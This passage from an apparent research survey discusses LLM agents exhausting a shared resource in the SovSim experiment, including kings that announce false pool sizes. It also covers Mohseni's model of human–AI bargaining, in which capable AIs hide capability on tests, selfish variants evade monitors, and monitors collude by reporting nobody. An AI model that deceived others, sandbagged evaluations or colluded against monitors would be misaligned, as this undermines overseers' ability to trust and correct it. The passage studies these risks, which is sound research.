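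Slow learning can help everyone. In the mixed populations of *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), slow learners kept reciprocal strategies after fast learners had dropped them, and cooperation later returned. But the Red King effect gives a weaker agent little protection against a more capable one. When one agent must insist and the other yield, a fast learner loses because it keeps adjusting to its partner. A more capable agent may be able to choose when to stop adjusting, much as Askenazi-Golan's firms choose how fast their algorithms learn.

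## What dominant agents do with a shared resource

In the game of insisting and yielding, an agent can gain by committing before its partner does. When several agents draw on one stock, the last to move can have the advantage because it sees what the others took and can take the rest. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave language models this advantage in a simulation called SovSim. Most of the models sustained the stock when the agents were equals but exhausted it when one agent could take everything left.

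### The rules of SovSim

Four agents, normally all copies of the same model, share a pool worth $120. In each round they take money from it in units of $3. Whatever remains then doubles, up to a cap of $120, but if less than $12 remains the pool is gone for good. A run lasts at most twelve rounds. In each round an agent that takes $z$ earns

$$\pi = \frac{z}{3} + \frac{P}{4}$$

where $P$ is what remains in the pool after everyone has taken. Taking one $3 unit gives the taker $1 and costs it $0.75 of its own share of the pool, so it comes out $0.25 ahead. The other three agents lose $2.25 between them.

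If nobody takes anything, each agent earns $30 a round. The pool refills completely as long as $60 remains, so the four agents can also take $15 each every round and earn $20 each. If all of them take $30, each earns $10 and the pool is empty.

Borah compared four conditions. In the first, four equal agents choose at once, and each may take at most $30. In the others, three agents choose first, and a leader sees their choices before choosing. The leader is either a boss, who has the same $30 limit as everyone else, or a king, who may take whatever is left. In the last condition, the king also announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and may misreport it.

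Even a selfish king has good reason to hold back. Suppose the other three, whom Borah calls peasants, take $12 each and leave $84. If the king takes all $84, it earns $28 and the game ends. If it takes $24, it earns $23 and the pool refills. If it took $24 for eleven rounds and all $84 in the twelfth, it would earn $281, about ten times what it would earn by taking everything in the first round.

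### How often the pool survived

Borah ran each condition five times with each of eleven models. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
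| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over the models, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could misreport the pool. The models differed greatly. GPT-4o sustained the pool in every run under both a boss and a king, while GPT-5 sustained it in every run under a boss but in none under a king.

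Borah ran each condition only five times, and the runs were not fully independent. The models always chose their most probable next word, so some runs came out nearly identical. Llama-3.3-70B's groups, for example, earned the same total in all five runs with a king. When Borah added more randomness, GPT-4o's survival rate under a king fell to 80%, and GPT-4o-mini's stayed at zero. The overall effect is still too large to put down to chance. Across the six models Borah analysed most closely, a king shortened the life of the pool by an average of 6.9 rounds.

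The word "king" might have prompted the models to act like kings in stories. Borah checked this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by renaming the agents "Agent A" and "Agent D", and the results hardly changed. The models in the experiment date from 2024 to early 2026. Stronger ones have since replaced them, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with those.

### Greedy leaders and wary followers

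Across the eleven models, the pool collapsed sooner when the king took a larger share of what the others left (a correlation of −0.86 between that share and survival time). Borah concludes that the most powerful agent largely determines the fate of the resource. Part of this correlation follows from the rules, since the game ends when a king takes everything. Kings played by Mistral-Large-3 and Gemma-3-27B did this in the first round of every run.

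GPT-5 does not fit the pattern. Its leader took almost the same share of the remaining pool as boss (37.3%) and as king (37.5%), yet the pool lasted twelve rounds with the boss and an average of 3.8 with the king. Much of the difference came from how much the followers took. Under a boss, GPT-5's workers took about $9 each, so the boss could take $30 without shrinking the pool. Under a king, its peasants took about $15.60 each in the first round. The king took $25.80, less than the boss usually did, but the group's total exceeded the $60 the pool could replace.

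Many peasants played by GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini took more because, as they argued in their written reasoning, the king would take whatever they left, so their only safe income was what they took themselves. This is correct if the king does take everything. A stronger agent's power to take can therefore ruin a shared resource before the agent uses that power. The peasants also could not talk to the king, punish it or leave, whereas the agents in Foley's simulation could at least avoid the bullies.

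The results for GPT-5's boss also show that the pool's survival is a poor guide to how the weaker agents fare. When the boss took $30 and each worker took $9, the boss earned $25.75 a round and each worker earned $18.75, compared with the $20 that equals can earn. The boss took more than an equal share in every round of every run. The $30 limit and the workers' restraint sustained the pool at the workers' expense.

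With Gemini-3.1-Flash, the roles were reversed. The peasants took more than an equal share in every round, while the king did so in only one round in twelve. The pool survived because the king, the stronger agent, took little enough to offset the peasants' larger shares.

Borah also tested whether the collapses came from poor reasoning, by asking six of the models separate questions about the game. All six could work out how the pool would regrow, and in 92% to 96% of cases they chose a sustainable plan over an immediate grab. Under a king, these scores were only weakly related to how long the pool lasted. GPT-4o-mini answered every question about sustainable amounts correctly, but when it played, it destroyed the pool within a round or two. As king, it compared only its payoffs for the current round. In one run it took $72 of the $78 available and described the remaining $6 as a reasonable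 amount for regrowth.

That mistake may be partly due to the prompts. The ones Borah published include the rule that the remaining pool doubles, but not the rule that it disappears below $12. A king who left $6 could therefore expect to find $12 the next month, and a full pool a few months later if everyone held back. The omission doesn't explain why some kings left nothing.

### What kings did with a chance to lie

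Across the six models Borah examined, kings who could misreport the pool announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. The prompt told them that the announcement did not have to be true, so this shows that they used a move the rules allowed. It is weaker evidence about whether they would deceive others unprompted.

As king, most of the models understated the size of the pool, which gives peasants a reason to take less. These kings took about nine percentage points more of what the peasants left than kings who made no announcement, and payoffs were less equal. The pool did not collapse significantly sooner. A false report can also protect the pool. In one run, o3's king announced $80 when the pool held $120, then took nothing.

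### The last round as a test of motive

Borah had two people label 360 samples of the agents' reasoning as either prosocial (considering the group's outcome) or individualistic. Leaders were usually less prosocial than followers. For GPT-5, the share of leaders' samples labeled prosocial was 80% when the leader was a boss, 25% when it was a king, and 0% when it was a king who could misreport. For GPT-4o, the shares were 78%, 90% and 50%. Each percentage is based on at most ten samples.

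The labels also cannot distinguish instrumental from final concern. Borah treats talk of sustainability as prosocial, but a selfish king with foresight would also talk about sustainability, because it would benefit from a full pool next month. In one run, GPT-4o's king took nothing in the first round and stated that its goal was to maximise its own long-term payoff.

The twelfth round separates the two motives better because every agent knows it is the last, so a healthy pool can no longer earn the king more later. GPT-4o's king took about $15 in the eleventh round and about $75 in the twelfth, reasoning that sustainability no longer mattered. Each $3 unit it took gained the king $0.25 and cost the peasants $2.25, so a small amount of final concern for the peasants, a coupling weight above one ninth on their payoffs, would have been enough for it to leave the pool alone. The most cooperative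 king in Borah's main comparison therefore behaved as though it had protected the pool only to earn more from it later.

Agents did not need power over others to behave this way. Groups of equals played by Llama-3.3-70B, Grok-4.1 and Gemini-3.1-Flash earned exactly $920 in every run, which is what four agents would earn by taking $15 each for eleven rounds and $30 each in the last.

A known ending also distorts earlier rounds. One of o4-mini's peasants argued that, with a fixed end and no way to enforce an agreement, everyone would take the maximum from the start. An experimenter could reduce this effect by ending each run after a random number of rounds and, in some runs, telling only the leader that the current round is the last.

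Varying the instructions would also help. The published prompts state each agent's payoff for the month and include no instruction to care about anyone else or to maximise anything. A model might treat this as a game to win, and might behave differently if the prompt described the peasants as people who needed the money to live. Because these agents are prompted and not trained on the game, their choices show how a model plays a role it has just been given, and there is no reward function from which to determine the king's goal.

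### The human bosses and kings

Borah took the payoff rule and the roles from an experiment with people. In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) put 280 students into anonymous groups of four, and each group played a single round for money. Elinor Ostrom was known for showing that communities can often manage shared resources without outside control, and the experiment tested what happens when power is unequal.

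With a shared pool, groups with a king earned significantly less than groups of equals, but groups with a boss did not. On average, each peasant left $13.41 of the $30 they were allowed to take, so the king faced a pool of about $70.

In Cox and colleagues' game, human kings withdrew about $48 from the pool and left about $22. The paper reports that kings took $18.16, which is the amount beyond an ordinary player's $30 limit, because its graph plots $30 minus the amount withdrawn. Leaving the $22 cost a king less than $2 and was worth over $16 to the peasants. Kings took most of the pool, but on average they gave up a little money even though the game had no later rounds.

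Borah compares the models' first-round takings with $18.16 and concludes that GPT-4o's king, at $17.40, behaved most like a person. If the comparison is with $48 instead, GPT-4o's king took far less than people did, and Llama-3.3-70B's, at $60, came closest. The first of twelve rounds is also a poor match for a game played once. In the last round, when there were likewise no later rounds to consider, GPT-4o's king took about $75, more than the human average.

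The students also played a version in which each began with $10 of their own. Every dollar they put into a common fund became three, and the king could then take from the fund. The possible payoffs were the same as with the shared pool, and the peasants put in about as much ($15.84 each, after tripling) as they had left in the pool. But the kings took an average of only $0.63 in this version.

Cox and colleagues explain this by reciprocity. Peasants who put their own money into a fund have been generous to the king, while peasants who take from a common pool have left him less. On this account, a stronger party's restraint depends on whether the weaker ones appear to have given or taken, even when the sums are identical. SovSim includes only the shared-pool version, so it may have tested the models in the setting where people are also least restrained.

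A later experiment let people play repeatedly, which is closer to SovSim's twelve rounds. In *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games*, Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2024) found that unequal power still lowered efficiency, most of all when players took from a common stock. The weaker players earned less than the stronger one when taking from the stock, but not when contributing their own money. The theoretical model in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* gives a similar result, with cooperation declining as power becomes more unequal.

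### Dominance without an advantage

SovSim's rules make one agent the king, but learning agents can also settle into unequal roles when the rules favour nobody. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of six agents on Chicken, a two-player game in which each player acts as a hawk or a dove. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove loses 2. Two doves get nothing, and two hawks lose 10 each. In every episode the agents met in random pairs, and each saw only which agent it was facing.

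Each agent learned which opponents to play hawk against and which to yield to by playing dove. Together, these habits nearly always formed a ranking. The positions were arbitrary, since 300 separately trained groups produced 248 different hierarchies. Only 17 of those hierarchies contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. When Rachum and colleagues made it harder for agents to identify their opponents, the relationships became less one-sided.

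A hierarchy could also persist after most of its members were replaced. Rachum and colleagues put two trained agents with four untrained ones, each taking the place of a former member. The newcomers' relationships with one another matched the old hierarchy in a median of 80% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The trained agents kept playing hawk against any newcomer in a place they used to dominate. If the newcomer fought back, both lost 10, but the trained agent had already learned to play hawk, much as the slow learner in the game of insisting and yielding keeps insisting while its partner adapts.

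It is not certain that the hierarchy reduces fighting, because Rachum and colleagues measured how one-sided each relationship was but did not report how often two hawks met. They counted a pair as having a dominant member if one agent's rate of playing hawk exceeded the other's by more than 55 percentage points. Two agents that play hawk 100% and 44% of the time would meet this threshold and still fight in 44% of their meetings. In the groups that Rachum and colleagues show in detail, most pairs became much more one-sided than this, so fights were probably rare by the end. Comparing the number of fights in groups with visible and hidden identities would settle whether the hierarchy reduces fighting.

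The payoffs suggest that every agent except the lowest-ranked would gain from such a peace. Agents that cannot tell each other apart have a stable arrangement in which everyone plays hawk at random 5 times in 13. They then fight in about 15% of meetings and lose an average of 0.77 each per meeting. In a perfectly settled hierarchy nobody fights, and the average payoff rises to 1.5. Even an agent that dominates just one of the other five loses only 0.6 per meeting, slightly less than it would without the hierarchy. The agent at the bottom loses 2 every time, which is worse than without the hierarchy, but it cannot do better by fighting because a hawk that meets a hawk loses 10.

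## What happens when the stronger agent no longer needs the weaker one

Cooperation in several of these experiments weakened when one side needed the other less. Garbus and Pollack's self-sufficient agent had little reason to trade, and bean plants that got nitrate no longer favoured their better bacteria. Mohseni modelled the case where the need shrinks to nothing, with humans as the weaker party and AI systems as the stronger. Mohseni argues that growing AI capability defeats the hope, held by some economists, legal scholars and heads of AI companies, that humans will stay well off because AI will go on needing them.

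### Mohseni's model

Humans and AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Humans get a share $x$ and the AI gets the rest. The human payoff is

$$u_H(x) = 1 - e^{-sx}$$

where $s$ is how productive resources are in human hands. More resources always help, but each addition helps less than the one before. Before AI, humans had everything and $s$ was 1, which gives a no-interaction baseline $b_H$ of $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 0.63. AI then raises $s$, so humans can match their old payoff with a share of only $1/s$, written $x_h$. If AI makes human-held resources four times as productive, humans need a quarter of all resources.

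The AI has its own goal, and its output towards that goal is

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \kappa(1-x) & \text{if } x \ge \bar{x} \\ \theta\kappa(1-x) & \text{if } x < \bar{x} \end{cases}$$

Here κ is the AI's capability, meaning its output per unit of resources. The share $\bar{x}$ is the minimum needed to keep human workers and institutions going. If humans get less than that, the AI loses their help and produces only a fraction θ of what it otherwise could. So θ measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can produce nothing without humans to 1 if losing their help doesn't reduce its output.

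The AI's payoff also includes some weight on the human payoff:

$$u_A(x) = (1-\alpha)\,G(x) + \alpha\,u_H(x)$$

Mohseni calls α the AI's alignment. An AI with alignment α makes the same choices as one whose reward is its own output plus α/(1 − α) times the human payoff, so α/(1 − α) is the equivalent coupling weight. An alignment of 0.5 corresponds to a coupling weight of 1, and an alignment of 0.9 corresponds to a weight of 9.

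If the two sides fail to agree, humans lose a fraction δ of their baseline, so their disagreement point $d_H$ is $(1-\delta)b_H$. This does not take a war, since an AI that outbids humans for land and energy also leaves them with less. The AI loses a fraction γ of its maximum output, which Mohseni sets to zero in most of the analysis. The agreement is the share that maximises

$$(u_H(x) - d_H)^{1-p}\,(u_A(x) - d_A)^{p}$$

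where $d_A$ is the AI's disagreement point and $p$ is its bargaining power, which covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit. Each side's gain counts from its disagreement point. Humans will therefore accept a deal that beats disagreement even if it leaves them worse off than they were before AI.

### How long exchange can protect humans

Suppose the AI gives no weight to humans, so α is 0. With all the resources and no human help, it produces κθ. If it gives humans a share $x$ that keeps them working, it produces κ(1 − $x$), which is more only if $x$ is below 1 − θ. Humans are better off than before AI only if $x$ is above $x_h$. A share that satisfies both sides exists only if

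$$\theta < 1 - \max(\bar{x}, x_h)$$

If humans need a quarter of all resources but could keep working with less, giving them that quarter is better for the AI than working alone only when its independence, the share of its maximum output it can produce alone, is below 0.75. At 0.6, the AI could give humans 30% and produce 70% of its maximum, which is more than the 60% it would produce alone. At 0.8, giving humans a quarter would leave it with 75% when it could have 80% alone.

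The AI's capability cancels out of this condition because it multiplies the AI's output by the same factor with or without humans. A more capable AI could still gain from exchange if it needed human help as much as a less capable one.

Meeting the condition means only that a good deal exists, and an AI with nearly all the bargaining power will offer humans the least they will accept. If humans would lose half their baseline without a deal and need 5% of resources to keep working, they would accept about 9.5%. That share gives them half the payoff they had before AI, even if the AI could produce nothing without them. If several AIs competed for human help, the share would rise, but never above 1 − θ.

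Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of settings. A deal that would benefit both sides existed in 62.3% of them, but bargaining produced one in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not forecasts. Mohseni also traced a path along which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power rise together, assuming that humans need a third of all resources. Without alignment, humans fell below their baseline when independence reached about 0.34, although a mutually beneficial deal remained possible until 0.67.

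The power to do damage also gives humans leverage. If the AI is fully independent, humans can secure their baseline only if the AI would lose a larger fraction of its output in a breakdown than the share they need, which is a quarter in the example. A fixed amount of damage matters less as capability grows. Damage equal to 30% of the AI's output when κ is 1 equals only 3% when κ is 10. An arrangement based on this threat would not be mutualism either, because the AI would do better if humans did not exist.

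Dependence also protects only the people who control what the AI needs. If several identical groups can supply it, they undercut one another until each gets no more than its disagreement point. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% of the population controls the AI's essential input and needs no alignment until the AI's independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 when independence is only 0.5. The gap arises because the example also assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict.

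### How much care a fully independent AI would need

When θ is 1, humans add nothing to the AI's output, and any share they get reduces that output. Mutualism must then depend on care. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, for example, holds that AI must care for humans as a mother cares for her baby.

Giving humans a share $x$ costs the AI κ$x$ in output. For the AI to prefer this to keeping everything, it needs

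$$\alpha\,u_H(x) > (1-\alpha)\,\kappa x$$

Because of diminishing returns, humans get the most payoff per unit of resources when their share is small. The cheapest way to restore their baseline is therefore to give them barely more than $x_h$, where the human payoff is $b_H$. Putting these values into the inequality and solving for α gives a lower bound on the alignment required:

$$\alpha^* \ge \frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h + b_H}$$

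The bound holds however the two sides bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it chooses the share itself, and the requirement is stricter because it must still want to give more when humans reach $x_h$. With a human need of one quarter, the figures are:

| Capability κ | Lower bound on alignment | The same bound as a coupling weight | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
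|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 40 | 0.99 |

The alignment column seems to level off near 1, but the coupling weight grows tenfold each time capability grows tenfold. The feeding example from the start shows why. The stronger agent gave up 2 units of food to give the weaker one 6 units of energy, so it needed a coupling weight above one third. If it learned to turn each unit of food into ten units of reward, it would give up 20 units of reward by feeding the weaker agent, and the weight would have to exceed 3.3.

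The trend towards perfect alignment depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources must grow without limit relative to that unit's value to humans at their baseline. An AI that had no use for more resources beyond some point would not meet this premise. The premise also fails if human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability. If $s$ rose tenfold whenever κ did, humans would need a tenth as much each time, and the lower bound would stay at 0.28.

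The figures also depend on the units Mohseni uses for the two payoffs, so 0.98 has no meaning outside the model. When independence, bargaining power and the loss to humans from conflict were all high, the median alignment required was 0.984 if the AI's goal output grew with capability and 0.511 if it did not.

An AI might also care about something that only partly tracks human welfare, such as a survey score. If half of that measure reflects the human payoff and the other half is constant, the AI's effective coupling weight is halved. At a capability of 10, an AI whose weight was just above the required 4 would then behave as if its weight were about 2.

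### Why the transition is hard to manage

Humans might stop AI development before they lose their leverage. In Mohseni's two-period version, humans can keep the first agreement permanently or let the AI become more capable and bargain again. Continuing could make both sides richer, but the AI cannot credibly promise to share the gains once it is stronger. Humans therefore sometimes stop development even though both sides would have preferred a binding deal.

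Moderate alignment can make this worse. In one example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100 between the periods. Halts that left both sides worse off than a binding deal happened in 65% of the later conditions when the AI had no alignment, 86% when alignment was 0.8, and none when it was at least 0.998. At 0.8, the weaker AI gives humans everything in the first period, so humans have more to lose when the stronger AI is less generous later.

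Humans also need to know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI they found to be highly capable, such an AI gains by doing badly on tests, whether or not it cares about humans. Mohseni shows that when hiding capability carries little penalty and highly capable AIs are not too common, they all hide it. Tests then do not reveal capability, and an AI caught hiding it is no more likely to be selfish than one that is not. Mohseni therefore advises against deciding whether to halt an AI based on capability alone.

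### Selection against generosity

Developers copy AI systems, modify them and retire them, so an AI population contains many variants. Mohseni assumes that each variant spreads in proportion to the resources it keeps. A caring variant leaves humans a share $x_a$ and keeps 1 − $x_a$. A selfish variant leaves them nothing, but monitors catch it with probability $q$ and then take away a fraction σ of its resources, so it keeps 1 − σ$q$ on average. Selfish variants spread if

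$$\sigma q < x_a$$

If caring variants give away a quarter of their resources and monitors take half of what a selfish variant has, the monitors must catch more than half of the selfish variants. Legumes face a similar problem when they sanction bacteria that provide no nitrogen. Mohseni counts any loss as a sanction, including losses from customers leaving or a developer retiring a system.

The monitors may be AI systems from the same population. Suppose selfish monitors report nobody. If a fraction $z$ of the population is selfish, detection falls from $q_0$ to $q_0(1-z)$, and the two kinds of variant do equally well at

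$$z^\dagger = 1 - \frac{x_a}{\sigma q_0}$$

Suppose a population made up entirely of caring monitors would catch 90% of selfish variants. With the other numbers unchanged, the tipping point is a selfish share of 1 − 0.25/0.45, or about 44%. If 20% of the population is selfish, a selfish variant keeps 64% of its resources on average and a caring one keeps 75%, so selfishness dies out. If 60% is selfish, a selfish variant keeps 82% and selfishness takes over. Better concealment lowers the tipping point. It would fall to 17% if caring monitors could catch only 60% of selfish variants, and if they could catch only 50% or fewer, even a single selfish variant could spread.

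Mohseni proves that if even one AI with resources falls short of the required alignment, the human share eventually drops to $x_h$ or below, however much the others care. When several AIs care about humans, each benefits from the others' gifts, so those that care less give nothing until those that care more have given everything. The givers then grow more slowly.

In another computation, 80% of the starting population had an alignment of at least 0.99 and only 1% had none. The average human payoff fell below the baseline three quarters of the way along the illustrative path when the mix of variants stayed fixed, but less than a third of the way along when selection was fast. The result depends on the assumption that variants spread faster when they keep more resources. If people run more copies of the systems that treat them well, the extra copies could make up for the resources those systems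 give away.

### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. Suppose some computing power could do $1,000 worth of medical work or $2,000 worth of engineering in an hour, while a human doctor does only $200 worth of medical work in that time. It still makes sense for the computer to do the engineering and the human to practise medicine, because using the computer as a doctor would give up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medical work. The human has a comparative advantage in medicine because people give up less than the AI does by practising it.

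This works as long as AI is limited by something that people do not need, such as computer chips. If the limit is energy, which people also need, AI owners might bid up its price until people could not afford food. Smith thinks chips are more likely to remain the limit, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little. In a 2026 repost of the essay, Smith stressed this exception and called for laws to keep data centres from taking too much land and energy.

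Salib and Goldstein (2026) use the same distinction in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it will pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing power for primes. If it is short of energy, it will maintain the servers itself, because people use more energy for the same job. It will also have reason to take their power supply. Salib and Goldstein add that a more capable AI might end the energy shortage by building fusion reactors.

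Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that humans add something, so θ is below 1. Exchange keeps humans at their baseline only if they add more than it takes to keep them there, which in the example is a quarter of the AI's output. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise notes that the principle does not guarantee wages above subsistence.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives a stronger argument that wages would hold up. In its model, artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do all valuable work given enough computing power. As computing power grows, AI takes over every kind of work that growth depends on. A worker's wage then approaches the value of the computing power needed to do the same job. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, but total wages are never lower than before AGI.

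To prove this, Restrepo imagines moving a small group of workers into a zone without AGI, where they would produce and earn what they did before AGI. If workers outside earned less than that in total, moving the group would raise the economy's output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so total wages outside must be at least as high as before, though some workers may still lose.

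The imagined zone works because its workers need no resources that the AI economy also needs. Restrepo notes that the argument fails if land or energy is scarce too, since the zone would have to compete for them. Even then, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise, and Restrepo assumes that people own those resources as well as their labour. In Mohseni's terms, people who can always return to their old way of life have a disagreement point equal to their baseline. The two models therefore differ mainly in whether people can keep the land and energy they live on. Mohseni makes all resources subject to bargaining, including those that Restrepo assumes people own.

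### Cheap to keep, or left alone

The AI researcher Yudkowsky (2024) argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that an AI would not leave Earth its sunlight merely because doing so required little sacrifice. A rich AI economy might need only a tiny fraction of its resources to support humanity, and Yudkowsky estimates that Earth's sunlight is about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77, and Yudkowsky argues that Arnault would not send a stranger that amount merely because he could afford it.

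Mohseni's model supports this, since an independent AI with α at 0 gives up nothing. But by the same formula, very little care would be enough if humans needed few resources. If they needed only 4.5 parts in ten billion of all resources, the lower bound on the coupling weight would be less than one ten-millionth at a capability of 100, and would not reach 1 until capability passed a billion. If human needs become that small, it matters a great deal whether training leaves an AI with slight concern for humans or none. Mohseni doubts that they will, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

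Barnett, whom Mohseni cites, argues that an AI that doesn't need humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that if the AI can get all it wants without touching what people have, δ is zero and humans keep their baseline. Mutualism would still end, but humans would be no worse off than before AI. Mohseni's definition of mutualism doesn't allow for this coexistence, because the AI's baseline is what it would have with all the resources. Any resources humans hold then count as a loss to the AI, even if it has no use for them.

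People may want to be able to correct an AI as well as to consume. An AI with a modest goal could easily feed them but would still lose something if they changed the goal. Mohseni shows that such an AI needs some alignment before it will accept correction, and more when corrections are more likely. The amount it needs doesn't grow with its capability.

### Law and property

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. In their model, an AI that attacks unprepared humans gains 5,000 once, and if both sides attack, each gets 1,000. Trade under enforceable contracts gives each side 3 a round. After 1,667 rounds, each side's total from trade exceeds the 5,000 from a successful attack. They also cite evidence from human affairs, such as lower religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading.

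Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally mean only that trade needs more rounds to outweigh an attack. This is true only for a very patient AI. With a discount factor γ (the one from reinforcement learning, not Mohseni's cost of conflict), endless trade is worth 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds the 5,000 from an attack only if γ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, the value that Hamon's farmers needed, trade is worth only 3,000. Even without discounting, the total would not exceed 3,000 if the AI gained 0.1% less from trade each round because it needed humans less.

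Peace can be better for humans than war and still leave them worse off than before AI. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that each side has an even chance of winning and that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so any settlement that gave humans more than 40% would be better for them than war, even if they had owned everything before. Salib and Goldstein compare peace with war because they want to prevent catastrophe, whereas Mohseni compares peace with the world before AI.

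They also accept that rights would do little good once human labour was no longer valuable to AI, or once an AI could attack while losing almost nothing. They expect only an extremely powerful AI to reach that point. Until then, the law could help by assuring each side that the other means to trade, since mutual attack remains an equilibrium in their model.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that a law all parties accept matters more than shared values, and that people could live on income from their property. Mohseni replies that somebody must enforce the law after humans lose their leverage. If another AI enforces it, the outcome depends on whether that AI cares about humans. Building the restraint into the AI itself is a form of alignment. Law could still preserve a good arrangement if AI systems had their own reasons to keep property secure, such as trade with one another. Mohseni's model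 leaves out this possibility because most of it treats AI as a single party.

### Mitochondria and working horses

Mitochondria seem to be a counterexample to Mohseni's argument, because they began as bacteria and have lived inside far larger cells since before the last common ancestor of animals, plants and fungi. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* (Karnkowska and Hampl, 2016) reports that they lost 1,000 to 3,000 genes or passed them to the host's nucleus as they became part of the cell, so the host now makes most of their proteins. In many microbes that live without oxygen, mitochondria have shrunk to remnants that supply no energy. The host usually keeps these remnants because they make iron-sulphur clusters that the cell's proteins need.

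The microbe *Monocercomonoides* has lost its mitochondria and makes iron–sulfur clusters with bacterial genes. *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* reports that its ancestors acquired these genes, probably before they lost the organelle. Novák, Treitli and colleagues (2023), in *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*, found no trace of mitochondria in two related species either, which suggests that a common ancestor lost them about 100 million years ago.

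This fits Mohseni's claim that a weaker partner disappears after the stronger one finds a substitute, but the substitute alone was not enough to cause the loss. A free-living relative, *Paratrimastix*, has the same bacterial genes and has lost the original way of making the clusters, yet it keeps a remnant of the organelle, which helps process amino acids. The parasite *Entamoeba* also keeps a remnant, which supplies no energy and probably no clusters but makes compounds the parasite needs to form cysts. Karnkowska and Hampl call the loss of an organelle extremely rare.

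A partner can therefore last by doing one small job if the job is worth more than the resources needed to keep the partner. In Mohseni's model, exchange can likewise survive at high independence if human needs are small enough. A partner that uses none of the stronger agent's resources may not need a job at all, like the useless symbionts that stayed inside their hosts in Kelley's simulation. But survival is a low standard, and Mohseni's baseline requires more. Mitochondria have survived, but they have lost most of their genes and can no longer reproduce independently.

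After tractors and motor vehicles replaced working horses, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half. Smith points out that horse feed was getting cheaper at the time, but city land for stables and the human labor needed to look after horses became too expensive. Horses could still pull loads, but their work was no longer worth the resources they used. Comparative advantage fails in this way when both parties need the same scarce resource.

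*On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep some horses, largely for entertainment. This does not show that people care about horses for their own sake, because entertainment is another use. Unlike humans, horses own nothing and have no part in making the law. They had no disagreement point to fall back on, so their decline is better evidence about what happens to a domesticated partner than to one with secure property.

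### Which assumptions a simulation could check

Mohseni's computations solve the bargaining problem directly, so they test the algebra but not whether agents that learn by trial and error would reach the same outcomes. Four of the assumptions would suit an experiment with learning agents.

Mohseni assumes that independence grows with capability. An experimenter could test this by training stronger agents with larger networks or more practice, then stopping the weaker agent from contributing and measuring how much output the stronger one loses. The result may depend on the simulated world. If new tasks keep appearing that the weaker agent can do more efficiently, the stronger one might never become independent.

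An experimenter could also test the gap between the baseline and the disagreement point by giving the stronger agent the power to block the weaker one's food, without changing how much the stronger agent needs the weaker one's help. Mohseni's model predicts that the weaker agent's share will fall even though it is as useful as before. Learners might not follow this prediction if the weaker agents respond to the threat by grabbing more for themselves, as GPT-5's peasants did in Borah's experiment.

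An experimenter could test the role of capability by multiplying the stronger agent's output by ten, both with and without the weaker agent's help. If the stronger agent's reward is only its own output, an exchange that worked before should continue. If it feeds a useless partner because of a fixed coupling weight, the feeding may stop, since it now gives up ten times as much reward for each unit of food. Capping the reward from its own output should restore the feeding.

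The selection result gives the most exact prediction. A simulation could test it with agents that inherit different coupling weights, reproduce in proportion to the resources they keep, and monitor one another. Populations that start with slightly fewer selfish agents than the tipping point should become generous, and those that start with slightly more should become selfish. If the agents also learn, they may get better at hiding or at catching one another, which would move the tipping point during the run.

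A simulation cannot settle whether future AI systems will have insatiable goals, because its designer decides how much reward an extra unit of food brings and whether there is a limit. Evidence has to come from AI systems whose goals nobody wrote down as a formula. Researchers would need to give these systems more resources than their task requires and see whether they keep acquiring more.

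## How care for offspring evolves or is trained

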